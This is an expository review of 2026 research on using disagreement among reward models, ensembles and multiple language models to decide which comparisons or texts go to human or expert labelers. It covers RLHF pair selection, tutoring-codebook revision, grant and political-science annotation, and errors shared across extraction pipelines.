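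Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, they subtracted the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. The mean of the ten differences measures the strength of the preference, and the standard deviation measures how much the models disagree about it. The table shows three of their examples. Its last two columns give the differences as probabilities, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

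| Request | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Probability of the recorded choice | Approximate spread of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| Help with a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | 50% | 5.5 points |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% | 0.01 points |

In the first example, the models agree that the person chose the worse response. In the second, they agree that the two responses are about equally good. Across the collection, the standard deviation was lowest for comparisons of moderate strength and rose toward both ends. Converting to probabilities reverses the order of these two examples, because large differences all end up close to 0% or 100%. The 2017 rule, which uses probabilities, would therefore select the running routine and pass over the probable labeling error, which shows up only in the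 mean.

About a quarter of the comparisons had a negative mean, even though the models had trained on those labels. To check whether such labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the human labels on 16% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest means, 54% of those with means near zero, and 96% of the 500 with the highest. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest means did worse than guessing on the validation set, and they did better when those labels were reversed.

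But reversing labels automatically is risky, because the ten models learned from the same people, and GPT-4 may share some of their preferences. If most labelers favor long answers, the models will score long answers higher, and a careful labeler who correctly chose a short one will seem to be wrong. Reversing that label would remove some of the little evidence against the shared error. An expert who reviewed the comparisons with the most negative means could restore the correct labels, but would still miss the comparisons in which labelers and models wrongly agreed on the long answer.

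## Two large tests of 2026 on which comparisons to label

By 2024, ensembles had picked useful comparisons for simulated robots but had failed to beat random selection on Reddit summaries. Two studies in 2026 tried again with language models and far more labels, and reached opposite conclusions. At Google DeepMind, Asghari and colleagues requested labels for the pairs of responses on which an ensemble disagreed most, and matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that a very similar rule produced worse language models than choosing pairs at random.

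### One hundred small heads on one language model

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble failed because its members all began as copies of one pretrained model. The members of the DeepMind ensemble share even more, since they all use a single language model with nine billion parameters, called the backbone. The backbone turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and small networks called heads turn the embedding into a reward. One main head gives the best estimate, and a hundred others form the ensemble. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters, whereas a hundred separate reward models would need 900 billion.

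Heads that learn from the same embeddings and labels could easily become near-copies. To prevent this, each member adds the outputs of two networks of its own, one with fixed random weights and one that trains on the labels. Where there are many similar comparisons, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so the members agree. But where there are few, the random parts remain and the members' rewards differ. This design is an epistemic neural network. It takes an extra input, here a number from 0 to 100, which selects the main head or one of the members. The spread of its outputs across the members measures epistemic uncertainty.

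The shared backbone also limits which pairs the ensemble can disagree about. If the backbone gives nearly the same embedding to a sound argument and a subtly flawed one, all hundred members will give them nearly the same reward, and the pair will look like a tie on which the members agree.

Training runs in a loop, with 64 prompts in each batch:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
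2. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that the labeler will prefer the first response, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The pair whose predictions have the highest variance goes to the labeler.
3. The labeler's choices update the main head and the backbone. Each member's trainable network then learns from the same choices while the backbone stays fixed.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's predictions, both for these prompts and for a fresh batch that needs no labels. The loop returns to step 1.

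Step 2 is the 2017 variance rule with a hundred members instead of three and 120 candidate pairs instead of ten. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral". Labeling the first pair would give the reward model almost no information about sentiment. A policy that answers the same prompt sixteen times will often repeat itself, so choosing pairs at random wastes many labels.

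### What online training gives and what selection adds

The tenfold saving comes from comparing two algorithms that differ in more than how they choose which comparisons to label. In the offline baseline, the initial policy generates all the responses before any training begins. The reward model therefore gets no labels for the kinds of response that the improved policy later generates. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start.

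Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate algorithms. One collects new responses from an updated policy after every 25,600 choices and retrains both models from scratch. The other, online training, updates both models after every batch of 64 choices but sends the labeler a random pair from the sixteen responses. Online training is the right baseline for judging pair selection because it changes the policy during labeling without using disagreement.

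Both intermediate algorithms did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance gave another large improvement. The tenfold figure combines the gains from training online and from choosing pairs by variance. Part of it would remain if the pairs were random, so a developer who already trains online should expect a smaller saving from selection alone.

The online gain also depended on a small change to the policy's training. The policy learns from each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, the training signals are +0.2 for that response and −0.2 for the other. Earlier online methods trained this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so on balance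 the policy's own responses become slightly more likely. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

The selected pairs train the policy as well as the reward model, so some of the benefit of selection may come from giving the policy two clearly different responses to learn from. The experiment does not isolate this effect.

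### A simulated labeler and a projected thousandfold gain

A simulator, not people, labeled the comparisons in this experiment. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices scored both responses, and the simulator drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the reward model is much larger than the policy, its preferences are more complex than anything the policy can represent, which makes the results more likely to carry over to people.

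In other ways the simulator is an easy labeler to learn from. The reward model assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, which the labels follow exactly. The simulator's random errors are also independent, whereas people often make the same mistakes. The same simulator then judged the final policies on 1,000 new prompts. If it overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write them gets a higher score, which counts as progress in the experiment.

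The paper also projects that one million labels with the new algorithm would match one billion with offline training, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation. For each algorithm, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rate w after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are fitted constants. On such curves, the number of offline labels needed to match the new algorithm grows as a power of the number of labels that algorithm uses. Going from 20,000 labels matching 200,000 to one million matching one billion implies a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230-fold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data.

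### Thirty models, a judge and six ways to choose a pair

Melikidze and colleagues used responses from a fixed set of thirty open-weight models, rather than from a policy that changes as it learns. The models ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, and each answered about 60,000 prompts. For every prompt, a selection rule picked two of the thirty responses. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average counted as the preferred one.

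The rules that predict quality use an epistemic neural network with twenty heads on a frozen reward model. It gives every response an estimated reward, plus or minus a margin that grows with the disagreement among the heads. Suppose four responses have these estimates:

- A: 3.0 ± 0.2
- B: 2.8 ± 0.2
- C: 0.0 ± 1.0
- D: −0.5 ± 1.0

InfoMax, the pure uncertainty rule, calculates the highest and lowest plausible probability that one response in each pair beats the other, and selects the pair with the widest range. The range is 18% to 92% for C against D and only 45% to 65% for A against B, so InfoMax selects C and D. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response quickly, so they compare A with B.

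The two new rules favor pairs with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other, which here is A over D at 99%. Double reversed Thompson sampling, or DRTS, draws a random reward for each response from within its margin and picks the response with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. In this example, it always pairs A or B with C or D.

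Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on each set of pairs and measured its average gain on four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and measured its gain on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response.

| Selection rule | Judge's mean score, winner | Judge's mean score, loser | Gain on four tests | Gain on reward benchmark |
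|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Pure uncertainty selection improved the language model about a third as much as random pairs did. Its lead on the reward benchmark was 0.019, below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues require for a meaningful difference. They repeated the comparison with three other sets of prompts. InfoMax was worse than random selection for the language model on all four sets. On the reward benchmark, InfoMax averaged 0.287 and random selection averaged 0.283. Uncertain pairs were thus about as useful as random ones for training a reward model, but clearly worse for training a language model directly.

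The rules that seek a quality gap did far better. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The chat test accounts for much of the average gain, but without it DRTS still gains 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for InfoMax. The reduction in pairs was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full data set.

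Some of the active rules' advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose each rule's settings by its results on these same benchmarks, while random selection has no settings to tune. In five repeated runs, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged 0.114 and 0.101 on the four tests, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. On the reward benchmark they averaged 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as random pairs did in the main comparison.

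### Why a clear winner helps

The four tests measure a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no reward model. For each pair, DPO makes the winner y⁺ more probable relative to the loser y⁻ by minimizing

−log σ( λ · [ log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

where π gives a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the starting model, σ is the S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability, and λ is a constant. The formula contains which response won but not by how much. At the start of training, a pair that the judge scored 4.86 and 4.68 therefore counts as much as one scored 4.75 and 1.97.

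This fits Melikidze and colleagues' explanation. When both responses are strong, the winner's advantage may be slight or accidental, so the model learns little from the comparison. A large gap gives a less noisy signal. They build on Geng and colleagues' 2025 delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. InfoMax had a further disadvantage. The largest models almost always got near-perfect scores, so the ensemble had little uncertainty about them, while small, older models were erratic. InfoMax therefore kept comparing weak responses with each other, and DPO made the better of two weak responses more likely.

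A large predicted gap also means that the label is nearly known in advance. In the example, the best estimate gives A a 97% chance of beating D, so the judge's answer provides only about 0.19 bits of information. Quality-gap rules therefore find good training examples, but not the questions that most need an expert. One of the baselines used no judge. It always paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed that the larger model had won. Its gain on the four tests was 0.137, higher than that of any rule in the table, although its gain on the reward benchmark was only 0.100.

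How much the gap matters also depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. InfoMax still gained only 0.013. With a third method, IPO, InfoMax reduced the model's mathematics score to almost zero.

### Close comparisons and optimal design

Research on optimal design points toward close comparisons instead. This branch of statistics plans measurements so that a few of them determine a model as precisely as possible. Its standard criteria minimize either the overall uncertainty about the model's parameters or the largest uncertainty about any prediction. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both criteria waste measurements when the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. An estimated reward difference of 2 ± 1.5 already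 makes the winner clear, while an estimate of 0.1 ± 0.4 does not, even though its margin of error is smaller.

They describe each pair by a vector z, assume that its reward difference is zᵀθ for some unknown θ, and divide the labels among the pairs so as to minimize

max over z of √( zᵀH⁻¹z ) / |zᵀθ|

Here H measures how much information the planned labels give, so the numerator is the uncertainty about a pair and the denominator is its true reward difference. Because θ is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates θ, drops the pairs whose winner is clear, and plans the next labels for the rest. Its guarantee is instance-dependent, meaning that the number of labels it needs depends on how close the actual comparisons are. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. However, the algorithm requests all the labels from its main rounds a second time, because its error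 bound does not hold for labels chosen using earlier answers.

A simpler version always picks the pair with the largest margin minus estimated difference. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A rule based only on margins needs on the order of 10,000 labels, because it keeps labeling all 100 equally. The new rule needs on the order of 200. On a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, reward models trained with the new rule were more accurate than those trained with random selection or four other methods.

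This is compatible with the quality-gap result because ranking every pair correctly requires labels for close pairs, while DPO learns best from clear ones. But trying to rank every pair correctly can be a poor use of an expert's time. If people prefer one response 51% of the time, it takes thousands of labels to identify the favorite reliably, and a mistake would hardly matter. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

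### What could explain the opposite verdicts

How the labels are used to train the language model probably explains much of the difference. At DeepMind, a comparison between two poor responses can still be useful, because it corrects the reward model, which then guides training on thousands of other responses. With DPO, the language model learns directly from the two poor responses. The results of Melikidze and colleagues support this explanation, since uncertain pairs did harm only when the language model trained on them directly. But even their reward models didn't clearly benefit from choosing pairs by uncertainty, so this can't be the whole explanation.

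The source of the responses also matters. Sixteen responses from one policy are fairly similar in quality, and they show what that policy currently gets wrong. In a pool of thirty very different models, the ensemble is most uncertain about the weak ones, whose mistakes the policy might never make. A quality-gap rule needs a varied pool. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to the fifteen largest models, its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, so a quality-gap rule might do poorly with responses from a single policy.

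Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy directly with DPO, updating it over three rounds, and added a bonus for responses unlike those in earlier comparisons. On new prompts of the same kind, its win rate was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% without the bonus. Uncertainty can thus help a little even when the policy doesn't learn from a separate reward model. The evidence is indirect because the bonus changes what the policy learns to write, not which responses a labeler compares.

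The two large studies also measure uncertainty differently. DeepMind's rule calculates each member's predicted choice and then the variance of those predictions, while InfoMax calculates a margin for each response separately. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 3 and 2.5, and another gives them 1 and 0.5. Both heads predict that the first response wins 62% of the time, so the variance is zero. If InfoMax sets its margins at two standard deviations, as in the tuned version, the same probability ranges from 3% to 99%. Melikidze and colleagues use a training penalty that pulls the heads toward a common level, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. InfoMax may therefore have chosen some pairs on which the heads did not really disagree.

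The choice between selecting within and across prompts cannot explain the difference, because both studies use every prompt and choose two responses to each. That choice may help explain the null result of 2022, since Gleave and Irving's rules could not replace a pair of near-duplicates. Neither 2026 study used human labelers. The DeepMind simulator chose randomly when two responses were close, while the Qwen judge followed a fixed procedure. Close comparisons should therefore have been noisier in the DeepMind study, where uncertainty selection succeeded.

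An experiment could settle the matter by varying these factors separately. Using one language model and one set of prompts, it would compare selecting pairs at random, by highest variance in predicted choice, and by largest predicted gap. It would test each rule with responses from either the current policy or a fixed pool, and with training either through a reward model or directly on the pairs. Each of the twelve combinations would get the same number of human labels, and people other than the labelers would judge the results. At 10,000 comparisons per combination and five minutes each, the labeling would take 10,000 hours. A much smaller first step would be to train a policy against the reward models that Melikidze and colleagues have already built from each rule's pairs.

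### A policy trained to cause disagreement

All these rules choose among existing model responses. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) instead train two language models to produce disputed comparisons. One writes a response meant to cause little disagreement among five preference models. The other reads that response and writes an alternative meant to cause as much disagreement as possible. Another language model supplies the correct answers for checking.

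On ordinary comparisons, the ensemble was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth where its members disagreed least and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helped predict errors, but the most disputed tenth contained only about a sixth of all the ensemble's errors.

Training the two writers raised the share of comparisons that were both highly disputed and wrongly judged from 4.4% to 9.6%, so an expert given the disputed comparisons would find more than twice as many errors per comparison generated. About half of the ensemble's errors on the trained writers' comparisons still fell below the disagreement threshold, and the expert would not see those. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the errors the expert finds makes the preference models more reliable.

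## Tutoring transcripts: sending experts the cases on which six language models split

In most of the experiments so far, an expert's label became training data. Language models can also follow written instructions, so experts can use disputed cases to improve the instructions instead. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of online mathematics tutoring.

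Their project sorts tutors' remarks into 29 categories, such as "giving a hint", "giving an answer" and "encouraging", plus "none". Two veteran mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences wrote a codebook that defines each category and gives examples and counterexamples, so that models could label far more transcripts than the two of them could read. The distinctions are difficult even for the teachers, who chose different labels for 336 of the first 825 remarks when they worked separately.

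The experts finished a first draft in January 2026. For the next six months they met every week to label more remarks, settle their differences and revise the rules. By July they had a final codebook and another 4,032 agreed labels, and each estimated that they had spent about 300 hours on the project.

He and colleagues then went back to the January draft. Six models from six companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) used it to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen. The researchers scored each remark by vote entropy on the 0-to-1 scale, where a five-to-one split scores 0.25, an even split between two labels 0.39, and six different labels 1. The average score for each category ranged from 0.19 for telling a student that an answer is correct to 0.64 for "revoicing".

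The researchers used models from six companies because giving one model different personas had produced too little disagreement. In an earlier test, they gave four models personas of the two experts, drawn from the experts' own writing, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 to 0.90 when the same model had different personas or none, but only 0.48 to 0.64 when different models had the same persona. A committee of personas would therefore have missed many of the disputes that separate models produce.

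### Three ways to use the experts' time

The experts gave their input in three ways, and each time another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drafted the new codebook text:

1. Editing: GPT-5.6 Sol read disputed remarks, along with the six models' reasons, and proposed revisions. The experts accepted, rejected or rewrote them for 12 categories.
2. Answering questions: GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring ambiguities in 12 other categories and wrote six questions about each. The experts wrote 72 answers without seeing the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook from these.
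3. Labeling with reasons: For the same 12 categories as in the second method, the researchers selected 120 disputed remarks, ten per category. The experts saw each remark in its conversation but not the models' labels. They chose a label and explained why. GPT-5.6 Sol used their reasons to revise the 24 categories they had chosen.

The six models then labeled the 4,032 test remarks with each codebook. The researchers combined the models' votes in eight ways and averaged the results. The table includes F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrongly applied and missed labels. Its last column covers the ten categories with the most disagreement. For editing and questions, the table shows only the most accurate version.

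| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1, all categories | F1, most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | – | 53.4% | 0.536 | 0.295 |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% | 0.547 | 0.323 |
| Editing | 53 minutes | 53.7% | 0.557 | 0.346 |
| Answering questions | 179 minutes | 60.5% | 0.613 | 0.526 |
| Labeling with reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% | 0.658 | 0.568 |
| July codebook | about 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.583 | 0.429 |

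Editing barely improved the score. Another version, which kept the January text for every category the experts had not reviewed, scored only 52.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a rule for a borderline case, it had to guess how the experts wanted the case classified. An expert who reads a plausible rule without a case to apply it to may not notice that the guess is wrong.

Other attempts to replace the experts also failed. On a separate set of 586 remarks, two automatic methods for improving instructions lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 48.7% and 51.2%. In another test, two copies of GPT-4o started from the experts' conflicting labels and debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' eventual decision in 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when given personas.

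Answering questions took about as long as labeling, but both experts rated its mental effort at 7, the maximum, compared with an average of 3.5 for labeling. They also found it the best method for noticing distinctions they had not considered, which could make it useful early in a project.

### One decision, thousands of remarks

Correcting the labels of 120 remarks would have fixed at most 1.8% of the 6,595, but an expert's reason for a label can apply to many more. For example, an expert might explain that a remark is a hint rather than an answer because the student still has to work out the last step. Once this rule is in the codebook, the models can use it to label other remarks on which they split between the same two categories.

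If the accuracy gain of 11.5 percentage points also holds for the 6,595 remarks, about 760 more of them now have the right label, or six for each expert decision. With 100,000 remarks, the gain would be 96 for each decision, with no additional expert time. Training labels also affect other items, but the model has to infer the rule from them, and 120 labels spread over 30 categories would be only four per category.

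A bad rule affects as many cases as a good one. All three codebooks that contained unguided revisions by GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without expert editing, lowered F1 on the ten categories with moderate disagreement, from 0.546 to between 0.517 and 0.535. Categories overlap in the remarks they could cover, so widening one definition can take correct cases away from another.

### The missing random cases

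The study shows that having experts explain their reasons for a few hours can greatly improve a codebook. Because none of the three methods gave the experts randomly chosen remarks, we can't tell whether the gain came from choosing remarks on which the models disagreed.

A random sample might have worked well here. With the January draft, the models were wrong on 47% of the test remarks, so 120 random remarks would have included about 56 errors. Even if the models had been wrong on every disputed remark, choosing remarks by disagreement would only have about doubled that number. Where models are right 95% of the time, 120 random remarks would include about six errors, so good selection could matter far more.

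He and his colleagues also selected cases only partly by disagreement. They took four categories from each of the high, middle and low ranges of disagreement. Within each category, they first looked for remarks that added competing labels not yet represented, and used vote entropy only to break ties. Spreading the cases over many categories and kinds of confusion may have helped as much as choosing disputed ones.

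Some results support using disagreement to find where the codebook needed work. The ten most disputed categories had by far the lowest F1 at the start. They cover 28% of the test remarks but account for nearly two-thirds of the overall gain in F1 from labeling with reasons. However, most of the July codebook's gain was also in these categories, and the experts had made those revisions without using the models' disagreement.

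The experts' experience also complicates the result, because they had written the July codebook and labeled every test remark before the experiment began. Their three hours drew on some 300 hours of earlier work, and a newcomer to the data might achieve much less. The experts probably knew a good deal that the July codebook did not convey to the models, and put it in writing when they explained individual cases.

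Labeling with reasons also came last, after each expert had edited six categories and answered 36 questions. One expert said the quality of their responses had changed as they worked, so practice may explain some of the method's advantage over the other two. The number of categories revised may also explain some of it, since the best question-based codebook changed 25 categories and the others only 12.

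The missing comparison with random cases would take little expert time. For each target category, the researchers could draw ten remarks at random from those that at least one model gave that label, then collect labels and reasons as before. At the pace of the original experiment, 120 cases would take less than six hours of expert time in total. Half the experts would have to start with the random cases and half with the disputed ones. Ideally, none of them would have labeled the test set.

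### A comparison that includes chance

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) compared model-guided review with a form of random selection. The aim was to estimate how much private grant money US universities receive for research. The data contain 121,070 distinct grant descriptions, such as "General support" and "Cancer research". Three language models and a rule-based program read them all, and their estimates of the total ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion.

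Three people labeled a sample of 651 descriptions. Koomullil then hid these labels and simulated a review in which each method could reveal only 100. The baseline drew descriptions at random, with probability proportional to the money involved. The other method multiplied the money by the expected error in the prediction for that description, which it estimated with a regression trained on the labels revealed so far. Its typical error in the estimated total was 42% lower than the baseline's. Such errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so the baseline would need about three times as many labels to match it.

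The regression used the models' labels, the wording of each description and the money involved, so the result cannot be attributed to disagreement alone. In a related test, guided selection with an uncalibrated predictor, one whose probabilities had not been adjusted to match human labels, did worse than the baseline. The gain also depended on which human labels counted as correct, and was between 9% and 36% when they came from a single reader or the majority instead of from the three readers' decisions after discussion.

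Koomullil found that poor error estimates did less harm when every description had a minimum chance of selection, the same safeguard as in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a similar rule, which samples texts in proportion to their predicted error but mixes in 10% uniform random sampling.

The three readers agreed in only 77% of cases on whether a description named research. Replacing one reader's labels with another's could move the estimated total by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the interval for sampling error. The readers later discussed the 152 descriptions on which they had split and agreed on a label for every one. In 53 of these cases, that label differed from the one most of them had originally chosen.

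### When the question is unclear

Models may disagree because some lack the knowledge to answer, or because the question has no single right answer, as with the earlier question about what is on the shelf.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that texts that divide models also tend to divide people. They took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each, and had 13 models and three trained people answer them independently. They measured the models' disagreement with the 1992 algorithm's formula for the chance of a query, 2p(1 − p), where p is now the share of models that answered yes. On the seven tasks where people agreed most overall, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075, out of a maximum of 0.5, when the three people were unanimous about a text and 0.250 when they split.

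Specialists had the same difficulty. For two of the studies, the researchers recruited five political scientists who worked on the topic. They agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on those where the models disagreed most, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Many of these disputes arise because the instructions leave something undecided. For example, the instructions for identifying emotive rhetoric in parliament did not settle whether routine thanks and praise count, and whoever wrote the question has to decide. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for another task, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed better with people, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

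They recommend that researchers first label a small random sample by hand, then review texts on which models disagree, because these are more likely to expose unclear rules. Having two experts label each disputed text separately is an easy way to tell an unclear rule from missing knowledge. In the tutoring study, each expert explained a different set of 60 remarks, so nobody knows how often the two would have agreed.

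### Agreement that a rubric imposes

Clearer instructions can produce agreement without settling what a text means. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. In one condition, the models described each comment's main argument in their own words. In the other, they chose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed. The table compares the models' most frequent answers.

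| Outcome | Own words | Expert categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The expert categories greatly increased agreement on themes, but partly because they gave the models fewer choices. The models used between 137 and 237 themes on average in the first condition and only 15 or 16 in the second. A rise in agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that new instructions are better. The tutoring study avoided this problem by testing each codebook against the experts' labels.

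Najera and colleagues treat the remaining disagreement as a sign that a comment can be read in several ways. For example, one convenience store worker objected that minimum stock levels would cause perishable food to spoil. One model labeled this "inventory waste", while the other three wrote of the burden or impact on small businesses. Both descriptions are fair, and if an expert marked one wrong, the summary that officials read would lose part of the comment.

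Some of the disagreement must still be error. On 150 comments that the researchers had labeled with the expert categories, the best model chose the same theme as the researchers 70% of the time and the worst only 41%. Such a large gap would be surprising if every dispute were between equally good readings.

To see how other interpretations affect a person's judgment, the researchers had one annotator label 40 comments, look at the models' labels and then reconsider. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched a theme that a model had proposed, and the other nine did not. The test had only one annotator and no measure of quality, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements. It does suggest that seeing the models' labels influences people's own, which is a reason to collect an independent judgment first, as He and colleagues did.

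When some texts remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for the share of "yes" texts instead of forcing a label on each one. If 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 300 of the other 900 are clearly "yes", the share is between 30% and 40%. Disagreement among models is only a rough guide to which texts are ambiguous, so people also judge a random subset, and the researchers use those judgments to correct the range.

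## Debt contracts: errors that four systems share

A company that borrows money often promises its lender to keep some financial measure within a limit, such as debt of no more than four times earnings. This promise is called a financial covenant, and the limit is its threshold. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had language models search US companies' annual reports for numerical thresholds, then checked reports on which all the models had agreed.

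The sample contained 15,600 reports from 2000 to 2025, some with loan documents attached. Keyword rules selected passages, typically about 12% of a document. Four systems, each built on a different open-weight model, extracted information from the same passages with the same instructions. Automatic checks then removed some of it, such as thresholds whose supporting quotations did not match the passage. A system's answer for a report was "yes" if at least one numerical threshold remained. All four systems gave the same answer on about 89% of reports. A process that sent only disputed reports to people would have accepted all of these answers without human review.

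Two language models from outside the pipeline, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 of the reports in full, including the attached loan documents.

| Answers of the four systems | Reports | Read in full | Threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | 2,834 | 140 | 138 |
| Split | 1,736 | 60 | 48 |
| All no, loan document attached | 833 | 60 | 11 |
| All no, no loan document | 9,458 | 120 | 5 |
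| All no, no passages selected | 739 | 40 | 0 |

A unanimous yes was nearly always right. Of the 220 reports with a unanimous no, 16 (7%) did state a threshold, but the sample deliberately included many reports with loan documents, where misses were most common. Scaling each group's rate to the group's size gives about 550 misses among 11,030 reports, or 5%. Gun's own estimate, which also includes 50 misses found separately, is 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 9.2%.

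About 31% of reports state a threshold. All four systems missed it in about 3.7% of all reports, or roughly one in eight of those that state one. No system's recall, the share of reports with a threshold that it finds, can therefore exceed about 88%.

The readers were also language models, so they could make the same errors as each other. They agreed on 410 of the 420 reports, and Gun settled the other ten. If both readers overlooked a threshold that the four systems had also missed, the 5% estimate is too low. The estimate also depends on what counts as a threshold. It falls to about 1% if we count only the plainest kind, a number the borrower must meet at every test date.

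### Why all four systems missed the same thresholds

In none of the 16 cases did the models simply overlook a threshold that they had in front of them and had been asked to record. The causes were:

- In eight cases, Gun's definition included the clause, but the instructions did not ask the models to record that kind of clause as a covenant threshold.
- In five, the clause was outside the selected passages.
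- In two, the threshold was a formula, and the automatic checks accepted only numbers.
- In one, all four systems extracted the threshold, but the sentence ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number in the middle, so the check discarded all four.

Half of the misses thus occurred because the instructions did not match what the researcher wanted. The committee could not reveal this mismatch because every member had the same instructions.

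Gun shows why with a short piece of algebra. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let ⊕ mean that a 1 on one side flips the answer on the other. Each system's answer is then

answer = truth ⊕ shared error ⊕ own error

Comparing two systems cancels the truth and the shared error, which are the same for both, and leaves only the difference between their individual errors. The disagreement rate would therefore be the same if the shared errors were ten times as common.

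Gun tested the effect on the real data by keeping every extraction fixed and changing only whether thresholds in the attached loan documents counted. Counting them raised each system's share of yes answers by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the disagreement between any two systems by at most 0.3 points. It also changed a research finding, reducing the measured rise in the share of reports with a threshold between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 from about 13 points to less than 8.

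More elaborate statistics on the same answers don't solve the problem. Gun fitted a standard model that estimates each labeler's accuracy from the labels alone. For a report with four "no" answers, the model estimated a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that the report states a threshold, while the readers' figure was about 1 in 20.

A new committee member can expose some shared errors. In 56 reports, all four systems extracted a covenant from the main text but attributed it to something other than a loan, usually bank regulation. The 50 misses that Gun found separately came from these reports. A fifth system, run later on the same passages, correctly counted 41 of the 56, so a committee that included it would have disagreed on those 41. But no new member could have found the clauses that were missing from the passages.

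### How many independent judges a panel contains

Models can also share errors that don't come from a faulty pipeline. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of language models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21 across all pairs.

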